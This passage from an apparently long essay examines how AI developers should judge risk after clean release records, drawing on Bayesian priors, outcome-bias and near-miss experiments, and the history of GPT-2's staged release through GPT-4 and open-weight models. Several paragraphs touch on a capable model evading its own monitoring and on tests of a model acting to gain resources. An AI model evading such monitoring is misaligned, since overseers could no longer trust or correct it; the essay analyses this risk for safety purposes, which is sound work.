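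Littlewood and colleagues also found that assessors can be certain a new system improves on the old one and still misjudge it. If they start from what they believed about the old system, and the new one then passes its tests, their conclusion will be too optimistic. In an invented example, engineers think an old program is equally likely to be flawless or to fail once in 10 uses. They are sure the new one is at least as good, because it is flawless if the old one was and otherwise fails only once in 100 uses. It passes 50 tests. If they start from the old program's figures, 50 passes make it very unlikely that the program is flawed, and they estimate a failure probability of 0.05%. But a fault that shows once in 100 uses could easily escape 50 tests, and the correct estimate is 0.38%, about seven times as high. Safety training that removed an AI model's conspicuous misbehaviour but left the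 rare kind would create the same problem.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues analyzed a case where the old record does help. The same self-driving vehicle moves from winter to summer traffic, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer ones without a failure. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing. This case is more favorable than an AI release, because the vehicle stays the same and the new conditions are milder. A new AI model is a different system, and people often use it for harder tasks.

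### An illustrative example

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains a convenient way to write down a belief about an unknown probability. Beta(*a*, *b*) is equivalent to having seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. In a made-up example, a developer starts with a Beta(1, 19) belief about disasters, as if it had seen one disaster in 20 releases, so it puts the risk at 5% a release. Each clean release adds one to *b*. After 30 clean releases the belief is Beta(1, 49), and the developer's estimate of the risk falls to 1/50, or 2%.

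Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the next model belongs to a new regime, with abilities so different that the earlier record is irrelevant and the 5% risk applies again. The risk becomes 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.9%. Suppose also that a disaster in the old regime does 100 units of harm and one in the new regime does 1,000.

| Situation | Risk of disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first release | 5% | 5 units |
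| After 30 clean releases, no change of regime | 2% | 2 units |
| After 30 clean releases, 30% chance of a new regime, same harm | 2.9% | 2.9 units |
| After 30 clean releases, 30% chance of a new regime, ten times the harm there | 2.9% | 16.4 units |

The last figure is 0.7 × 2% × 100 + 0.3 × 5% × 1,000, or 1.4 + 15. On these assumptions, the developer should be more cautious than it was at the start, even though its record is clean and it correctly thinks a disaster is less likely. More clean releases of the old kind would not change this, because they can only reduce the 1.4. The result would also hold if the chance of a new regime were well below 30%, since any chance above 6.25% puts the expected harm above the original 5 units.

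The 2% figure depends on both the developer's initial estimate of 5% and how confident the developer was in it. The priors Beta(0.1, 1.9) and Beta(10, 190) also have a mean of 5%, but 30 clean releases reduce the first to 0.3% and the second only to 4.3%. Winkler and colleagues warn that when an event has never happened, even priors that statisticians regard as neutral lead to very different estimates.

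Whoever proposes the 30% should be able to point to evidence for it, such as a test in which the new model does what earlier ones could not. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss any record by imagining a new regime. Earlier jumps in ability are also evidence. If the developer has come through four of them without a disaster, it can treat them as a separate set of trials, but four trials reduce the 5% only to 4.2%.

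The example also shows how a developer could drift while making a defensible decision each time. If the chance of entering the new regime is only 3% at each release, the expected harm is about 3.4 units, which is less than at the start, so relaxing looks reasonable. Over twelve such releases, the chance of entering the new regime at least once is 31%.

### The case for learning from deployment

A developer that refuses to learn from its releases also makes a mistake. By the laws of probability, a clean record must lower its estimate of the risk, unless it was already certain of the risk or a clean record was equally likely at every level of risk. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticize assessors who discard an old record entirely, because doing so wastes information and adds to the cost of new tests.

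Deliberately pessimistic estimates can even hide a danger. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 negative results. Nobody had yet seen a false positive. The rule of three, which is meant to be cautious, puts the false-positive rate at up to 3 in 13,000. Using that rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using their best estimate of the rate. An AI developer would make the same error if it deliberately overestimated how often its misuse monitor raises false alarms, because it would be too slow to believe a real one. Winkler and colleagues recommend being candid about everything one knows instead of being conservative about each number.

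A developer can learn things from deployment that it has no good way to learn in a laboratory, such as which kinds of misuse people attempt, how they get around the safeguards, and how quickly a successful trick spreads. Deployment also exposes rare faults. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running time would appear about every two days if a million copies ran continuously. And some threat models, meaning accounts of who could use a model to do what harm, turn out to be wrong. If analysts predicted that a model with a certain ability would set off a wave of some crime within a year, and millions of people used it for two years without any such wave, the developer should stop working on that threat at that level of ability. Keeping safeguards against it would inconvenience honest users and take staff away from more likely dangers.

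Aviation also shows that an industry can safely learn from operation. When regulators certify a new type of aircraft, they cannot know that it will be safe for its whole service life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that they need enough confidence only for the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues apply this reasoning to self-driving vehicles. They consider intuition notoriously unreliable on such questions, so they calculate how far a fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. Each safe period extends that distance, but a fleet that grows quickly uses it up sooner.

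This is calibrated learning with the arithmetic done in advance, and a staged release of an AI model can follow the same logic. But the calculation assumes that every trip carries the same probability of an accident, so the developer has to start again when it replaces the model. The method also works by exposing people to the risk in small amounts, so it suits harms that stay small when few people have access. It is a poor way to learn about a disaster that a single user or copy of the model could cause.

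### What carries over to stronger models

Nothing may have gone wrong with earlier models because they were unable to do the harm, because nobody tried, or because the safeguards worked. The record is the same in all three cases, but how much of this evidence applies to a more capable model depends on which explanation is correct.

Evidence about people from earlier releases is the most likely to hold for a new model. The number of users who attempt misuse, the methods they use and the time staff need to respond should change only gradually from one model to the next. But a stronger model may attract attackers who are more skilled, because it is more useful to them.

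Evidence that a safeguard worked on past models carries over only in part to new ones. If a filter has stopped thousands of real attempts to get dangerous instructions, its developer has good reason to expect it to stop similar attempts on the next model. The developer has less reason to expect this for new kinds of request, or for a model that can put the same content in forms the filter has never been used on. Safe behaviour by weak models is very little evidence that safeguards will work against a model that might itself try to get around them. If no earlier model could have evaded its monitoring, there would have been no evasions even if the monitoring was useless, so their absence is no evidence that it works.

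For the same reason, if earlier models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, its absence should not reassure anyone about a model that is strong enough. The case is more complicated when the threat model was mistaken. Suppose chatbots did not lead to biological attacks because would-be attackers lacked laboratory skill rather than written instructions. That explanation also applies to any later model that only provides better instructions. But once tests show that a model can guide a beginner through the laboratory work, the years without an attack are no evidence that this model is safe.

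## Experiments on how people judge risk after good luck

Psychologists have tested whether a clean record leads people to lower their estimates of risk further than the laws of probability justify. Because experimenters control the odds, they can show two groups the same risky decision and change only how it turned out. If the groups then judge the decision differently, luck has influenced them.

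### Judging a decision by its outcome

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 medical decisions to rate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all such pairs, the version with the good outcome scored 0.7 points higher. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. Afterwards, they asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but outcomes had affected those students' ratings too.

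The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than was in the description. Baron and Hershey therefore had 40 students rate choices about money in which the result depended on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated a decision to gamble about 10 points higher if the gamble won.

In another experiment, 111 students said whether they would let a classmate choose for them between two decks of cards, where a red card won $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew red from the unknown deck, switched to the half-red deck and won again. Switching was a mistake, because the first red card was a reason to think the unknown deck was better. In another version, the classmate drew black from the unknown deck and rightly switched, but lost again. After the two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate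 choose and one became less willing. After the two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The first experiment was very small, so *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Most participants thought that outcomes should count, so they may not have regarded their ratings as biased. The few dozen who thought outcomes should not count still showed a gap of 0.64.

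Neither study included people who never learned the outcome, so the gap could come from harshness after a death instead of leniency after a success. Only leniency would help explain drift. Harshness matters too, because tightening rules after an incident is not proof that an AI developer has learned. It could be reacting to bad luck. Aiyer and colleagues mention a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative.

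Baron and Hershey also explain when outcomes are legitimate evidence. An outsider who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can learn from the result, and so can anyone facing a series of similar decisions with unknown odds. Both conditions hold for AI releases. The experiments mostly removed these conditions by stating the odds, which made the outcome uninformative. They show that people still give such outcomes some weight, but they don't measure how much people overweight a clean record that does provide some evidence.

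### How people read a near miss

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a manager whose project had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Both groups rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. If a company's leaders judge their staff this way, they will promote people who took bad risks and got away with them, and nobody will ask them to explain the risk.

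In a second experiment, students ran the daily operations of a wheeled vehicle in a computer simulation. Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses, and that group took more risk. Both groups saw the same data on past failures, so the difference was not simply due to the cautious group knowing less about how often things went wrong.

The same researchers found a similar effect with hurricanes. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), people who had information about earlier near misses were less inclined to buy flood insurance. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports the effect among professional risk experts as well as the general public. Pilots may have the same problem, according to a study of close calls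 and decisions about weather described in PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, although most of the pilots studied flew small aircraft and had limited experience.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that a near miss can make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risk next time, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The researchers found this pattern among people deciding whether to evacuate their homes, take a cruise in hurricane season, or keep an oil rig running as a storm approached.

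In an article for PreventionWeb, Dillon calls the two kinds of event resilient and vulnerable near misses, and points out that almost any near miss can be interpreted as either. NASA officials and Feynman, for example, drew opposite conclusions from the same eroded O-rings.

One explanation for risky choices after near misses is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the details of the case at hand. Kirshner (2021) gives this explanation in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*. If it is right, a reassuring story can make people bolder even when they can see the failure rate, as the students in the simulation could.

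These experiments depend on a narrow definition of a near miss, as an event that only chance kept from becoming a disaster. Tinsley and colleagues, for instance, exclude last-minute heroic rescues. Because the researchers stipulate that luck prevented the disaster, they can easily say who is wrong. Outside the laboratory, people may disagree about whether it was luck. In one of Dillon's examples, a random pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide. If the trees are still standing, they may stop the next mudslide too, so the owner has some reason to feel safer. An AI developer whose monitoring catches a model's misbehaviour has to decide whether the monitoring is reliable or caught that case by chance, and the event alone may not be enough to tell.

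### Learning the odds from experience

About one child in 14,000 has seizures after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents and doctors can both look up this figure, but a doctor has also seen many vaccinated children, probably none of whom had a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues used this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) to ask whether people treat a rare event differently when they learn its odds from experience rather than from a written figure.

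One hundred students at the Technion in Haifa made choices between two options. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons and could press them as often as they liked, drawing one result each time, before choosing an option to play for real money. The table shows the four problems in which one option had a certain outcome. Each percentage comes from 25 students.

| Gamble | Certain alternative | Rare event | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
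|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |

Sampling made the students gamble more when the rare event was bad and less when it was good, as if the rare event counted for too little in both cases. It did not make them more fond of risk in general. The second row is the closest to a safety decision. Paying 3 for certain is like paying for a precaution, and it cost slightly less than the gamble, which cost 3.2 on average. Most students who had read the odds paid the 3, but most who had sampled gambled.

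Small samples explain much of this. The median student pressed the two buttons only 15 times in total, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times, with a 10% chance of the rare event on each draw. They will see it twice on average, but 392 will see it once or never, compared with 323 who will see it three times or more. The few who see it four or five times pull up the average, and nobody can see it fewer than zero times to offset them. A person's own record is therefore more likely to understate a rare risk than to overstate it. Someone who never draws the rare result may not know that it exists. In the last problem in the table, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32.

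Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. Critics reanalysed the data and argued that the students may have weighed what they saw sensibly, but had seen too little. The original results offer some support for this. When the rare event was bad, students chose the option containing it 92% of the time if they had seen the event less often than expected, but 50% of the time if they had seen it at least as often as expected. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error does not fully explain underweighting. Aydogan and Gao (2016) describe underweighting as the common view in this field.

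The dispute affects the choice of remedy. If small samples are the whole problem, people should judge risk well once they know the true odds or pool their records with others. If people also underweight the rare events they have seen, better records will not be enough. For an AI catastrophe, nobody knows the true odds, and even the pooled record of all developers is short.

### Learning from near misses in aviation and at NASA

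Some organizations do learn from near misses, and commercial aviation has the best-known system for it. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied whether US airlines improved after near misses, which it defined more broadly than the laboratory studies did. Georgetown University's account of the work quotes the international aviation body's definition: any occurrence short of an accident that affected or could have affected safety.

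The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk. This resembles the laboratory result, in which a near miss prompted caution if it looked like a disaster that almost happened. Madsen told the newspaper that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but might be overlooking those considered benign. Because near misses were not randomly assigned to airlines, the study is weaker evidence than an experiment that the obvious danger caused the improvement. It does suggest that even an industry with good reporting learns mainly from events that look like earlier accidents, and AI developers have had no catastrophe to compare their near misses with.

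The airlines' attention to near misses also depends on rules and skilled staff. According to a review on LSE's website of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, aviation's rules make it easier to report errors in a field that is sensitive to misconduct, and its investigators have working methods for interpreting brief departures from normal operation. Without these reporting rules, the person who knows most about a near miss may have a good reason not to report it.

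According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Madsen found that NASA catalogued near misses better, and made more improvements because of them, when leaders strengthened the safety climate and stressed the importance of the projects. Columbia flew at a time when staff reported few near misses, even though foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches. A low count of reported near misses can therefore mean that people have stopped reporting them. Similarly, an AI developer that starts to disclose more incidents may have become more attentive rather than more dangerous.

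Tinsley has since written that organizations often fail to learn from near misses, sometimes because of dysfunctional leadership but also because of basic psychology. The NASA evidence suggests that leaders can address the psychological causes too.

### From individuals to companies

The participants were students, members of the public, risk professionals, pilots, and NASA employees and contractors, not staff of AI developers. They worked alone on short tasks, often for little or no money. In Hertwig and colleagues' study, a point was worth two cents. Baron and Hershey's students judged other people's decisions, while managers reviewing an AI developer's record are often judging their own. Baron and Hershey suspected, but did not test, that people also become smug about their own lucky successes.

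A company also has review boards, written rules and sometimes outside testers. A board could correct an individual's bias if one of its members asks what would have happened with worse luck. It could also make the bias worse, as NASA's reviews did when each one started from the limit that the last had accepted. None of these experiments gave a group a safety standard and let it revise that standard repeatedly. They are evidence that good luck makes a risk look smaller, but normalization also requires people to turn that judgment into the standard for the next decision.

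An AI developer could easily test whether its own staff judge a risk more leniently after good luck. It could give two groups of reviewers the same test results for an imaginary model, and tell only one group that an earlier model with the same flaw had caused no harm because, by chance, no user had triggered it. That luck is not evidence of how dangerous the flaw is, so if the group that heard about it approved the release more often, its members would be making the same mistake as Dillon and Tinsley's participants.

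## Was the caution of early releases, from GPT-2 on, misplaced?

In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 because it feared misuse. No wave of misuse followed, and people who think AI developers worry too much still cite the episode. Outcome bias may partly explain their judgment, since they know what happened and OpenAI had to decide without knowing. Holding the model back could have been reasonable even if the forecast of harm was wrong or the precaution achieved nothing.

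### The staged release of GPT-2

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and can then write new text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, and listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. GPT-2 could write a coherent page, but only about half its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

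OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its results, but hoped that fewer would do so at first, which would give people time to discuss the implications.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The scores come from a Cornell University survey in which people rated how credible the model's news stories were.

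| Version | Released | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February 2019 | no score published |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion (the full model) | November 2019 | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report by OpenAI staff and outside partners, accompanied the last two releases of GPT-2. The researchers had monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, but this talk had declined by mid-May, and they found no clear sharing of malicious code. They concluded that the threat from less skilled people was not as immediate as they had thought, but warned that they could not observe governments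 or sophisticated criminal groups, which had the most means and motive.

People could clearly misuse GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on extremist writing, and it produced consistent propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one test found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples.

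OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, which it considered too low to use alone. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 articles are synthetic and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 95 synthetic articles but flags 495 genuine ones. OpenAI thought a practical system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, which would cut the false alarms to about 10.

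OpenAI justified releasing the full model partly by saying that its text was only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's. Comparing each model with the previous one can miss how much small increases add up. NASA's reviewers had the same problem when they judged each new anomaly against the last one they had accepted. OpenAI also had other evidence, including its monitoring. In August it had said that malicious use might change its plans, but it had not said how much misuse would be too much.

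### Critics and supporters in 2019

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. They thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Next Web blamed OpenAI's advance briefing of selected journalists for headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, when the news was a larger version of an existing model.

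Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organization fast.ai, took the danger more seriously. He estimated that another organization would need about $100,000 and at least a couple of months to reproduce the model. He welcomed the delay, comparing it to the practice in computer security of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details. But he most feared an attack by a foreign government, which could easily pay $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

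Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He distinguished technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from those that deceive. He argued that deception loses much of its power once people know it is possible, as happened with Photoshop, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. He also judged that nobody could directly misuse the samples OpenAI had shown. He wrote that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date.

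Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. Short comments don't need to be as coherent as news stories, so GPT-2's weaknesses would matter less in them. Zelikman expected someone to reproduce the model within months anyway, but thought AI researchers should practise making release decisions while the stakes were low.

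### Was holding back GPT-2 a mistake?

The warning was wrong about GPT-2 itself, or at least far too early. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who defends the caution, accepts in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the impact of the full release turned out to be "nothing". *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, comparing the release decision to a financial trade, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

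The precaution is easier to defend. OpenAI could release the model later if the fears proved groundless, but it could not recall the model once others had copied it. The delay lasted nine months, and useful smaller versions were available throughout. It did have drawbacks. Vanya Cohen, who helped to build a public copy of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. On balance, a short delay was reasonable, but it was a poor defence against governments, which OpenAI and Howard both considered the most capable attackers.

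There is little sign that the delay prevented any harm. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. Misuse did not surge after the full model came out, so the delay was probably not the reason it hadn't surged earlier.

Some researchers used the delay to study how readers respond to synthetic text and to build detectors, while OpenAI drafted a template agreement for sharing an unreleased system with outside researchers. OpenAI chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers wouldn't have to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Such a delay gives researchers less time as computing gets cheaper. Willison put the cost of training a model like GPT-2 in 2024 at about $20.

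### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. From June 2020, OpenAI let approved applicants use it over the internet while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list. This made access much looser, but OpenAI could still watch what customers did and cut them off, which was impossible with published copies of GPT-2.

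OpenAI's early fears about GPT-3 centred on disinformation. It reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common. It had therefore underestimated some harms and overestimated disinformation, which it learned by releasing the model under supervision.

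OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on November 30, 2022. Critics worried that it would produce convincing falsehoods and that students would hand in its work as their own, and both soon became everyday problems. Mowshowitz argues that its largest effects were indirect, because it set off a rush of interest and investment in AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Counting cases of misuse would miss these effects, even though someone applying Rasmussen's model would watch for this kind of competition.

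OpenAI then spent about six months testing GPT-4 and adding safeguards before releasing it in March 2023. It has given some later models less time. GPT-4's system card covered disinformation, weapons and whether the model could act on its own to gain resources. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to GPT-4. The system card also described the danger that the release would speed up a race between developers and lower their safety standards. Forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this danger. OpenAI did not wait, and the race intensified, although ChatGPT had already started much of it and nobody can say how much GPT-4 added.

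Meanwhile, open-weight models spread. Anyone can download their parameters, so the developer cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. Facebook released OPT-175B two years after GPT-3, and Tech Policy Press described it as an open alternative. Attempts to open access gradually sometimes failed. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Meta's LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers in 2023.

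The fear about open weights was that misuse would be irreversible. With text models, no public disaster has followed. Image models have done clearer damage. Since 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has documented offenders using openly available ones to make sexual abuse imagery of children, and nobody can take those models back. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after training a version for dangerous tasks to see how much harm an attacker could do with it. That precaution was more informative than the staged release of 2019 because it didn't depend on waiting for real misuse.

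### What became of the harms that OpenAI named

All four of the uses that OpenAI listed in 2019 are now real, but people carry them out with much stronger models.

Phishing shows the change most clearly. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. When an AI system researched the target and wrote the email without human help, 54% of recipients clicked the link. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while 12% clicked the link in an ordinary phishing email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, describes the use of AI in scams and fraud as well documented but finds little systematic data on how common or severe it is. We therefore don't know how much of today's fraud would disappear without these models.

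OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious use was more reassuring. OpenAI reported that attackers mostly added AI to existing methods, and that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. However, OpenAI sees only its own users and has an interest in a favourable comparison. Counting uses also doesn't measure how much money each one gained or saved.

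Synthetic text did flood the web. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles, though few of these appeared in Google's search results. The estimate relies on a detector, which has the drawbacks OpenAI found in 2019. Much of this text seems to be commercial filler rather than deliberate deception. This roughly fits Zhang's comparison with Photoshop, except that readers still have to sift through the filler.

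The best evidence on influence operations comes from a website with ties to Russia. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after it began using AI in 2023. The site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and readers found its articles about as persuasive as before. OpenAI had predicted this kind of cheaper, larger-scale propaganda, but it came four years later than a reader of the GPT-2 announcement might have expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes real-world manipulation with AI as documented but not widespread.

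### OpenAI's revised account and Brundage's reply

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a new explanation of the company's decision on GPT-2. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's intellectual work as well as they can, to arrive as a sudden jump. It reasoned that developers could practise for that moment only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it gave GPT-2 as its example. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of improving systems, and it concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

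Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he denies that anyone based the decision on AGI arriving suddenly. OpenAI released the model step by step and shared what it learned, and he considers this fully consistent with its present approach. Many security experts thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time. He also saw a burden of proof "being set up" under which OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

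The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage on the history. In its announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing the risk of ordinary misuse and did not mention a sudden jump to AGI. Clark did connect GPT-2 with AGI that August, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need "historical examples" of handling high-stakes research. But a developer can want such examples whether it expects AGI to arrive suddenly or gradually. Brundage slightly overstates the consistency, because in February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and staged release first appeared in the May update.

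Brundage's worry about the burden of proof is harder to confirm from the text. OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Neither statement fits a rule of releasing models until someone proves they are dangerous. Yet OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of too much caution and gave no example of too little, so a reader could easily conclude that caution is the error to avoid. At NASA the burden of proof shifted without anyone writing down a new rule, and Brundage was describing an early stage of the same process. A statement of principles cannot show whether this has happened at OpenAI, because that depends on how the company makes decisions when the evidence is unclear.

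### The case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing systems in steps, watching how people use them, and improving the safeguards before the next step. The argument for it holds even if GPT-2 was not harmless. Developers are poor at guessing how people will misuse a model, as OpenAI found with GPT-3, so safeguards based on guesses will protect against the wrong things. If developers release each system while it is still weak, their mistakes are small and other people have time to adapt. A developer that keeps its models secret until they are very powerful exposes everyone to a large change at once, with untested safeguards.

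OpenAI gave a recent example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored limited access. More work with the old tests would not have revealed these failures. However, the model had only a few users, all inside the company, and OpenAI could switch it off, so the example supports gradual exposure much more strongly than wide release.

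Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a broader reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. An invention changes little until people build products from it and organizations change how they work to use those products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, banks and regulators want evidence first. On this view, even rapid gains in ability leave time to notice and correct problems.

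They also argue that safety is mostly not a property of the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is marketing a product or phishing, so the defence belongs in places such as email filters. In their view, restricting models fails once others can build them and concentrates power in a few companies, so society should make itself resilient to misuse from any source. GPT-2 fits this argument well. Others reproduced it within months, and Solaiman and colleagues themselves expected platforms to catch abuse mainly through metadata, such as how quickly an account posts or how many accounts share an address, rather than by recognizing synthetic text.

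Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and change little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a similar limit. A cautious hospital will delay using a new model, but a criminal won't, nor will a developer that uses the model on its own systems. They can reply that defenders gain the same tools. That reply is plausible for phishing but less so for attacks that succeed before anyone can respond.

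Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. In an earlier statement on AGI, OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and dangers shifted, but it did not say what evidence would show such a shift. Without such a criterion, a developer can treat every uneventful release as a reason for the next one, which makes iterative deployment hard to distinguish from drift.

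### What one false alarm says about the forecasters

OpenAI attached no probabilities or dates to its warnings about GPT-2, so nobody can score them for calibration, which means checking whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Its record across several models suggests it was good at naming kinds of misuse but poor at predicting when they would become common or which would come first. The record does not suggest a steady bias towards alarm, since OpenAI also failed to foresee much of the misuse of GPT-3 and the failures of its long-running model in 2026.

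Even if a warning included a probability, one false alarm would reveal very little about whether that probability was too high, for the same reason that one release without harm reveals little about the risk. If a forecaster warns of a 10% chance of harm and no harm occurs, the odds that the true chance was 1% rather than 10% rise by a factor of only 1.1.

The false alarm is even weaker evidence about stronger models. GPT-2 was little help to people who wanted to misuse it because a person had to pick out the usable text, and later models removed that obstacle. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers the argument that AI, unlike global warming, does no harm until it reaches some specific point. If that is right, GPT-2 would have been harmless whether or not advanced AI is dangerous. A warning about a current model should be judged by tests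 of what that model can do, which OpenAI could barely run in 2019.

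## How developers' safety frameworks have changed between versions

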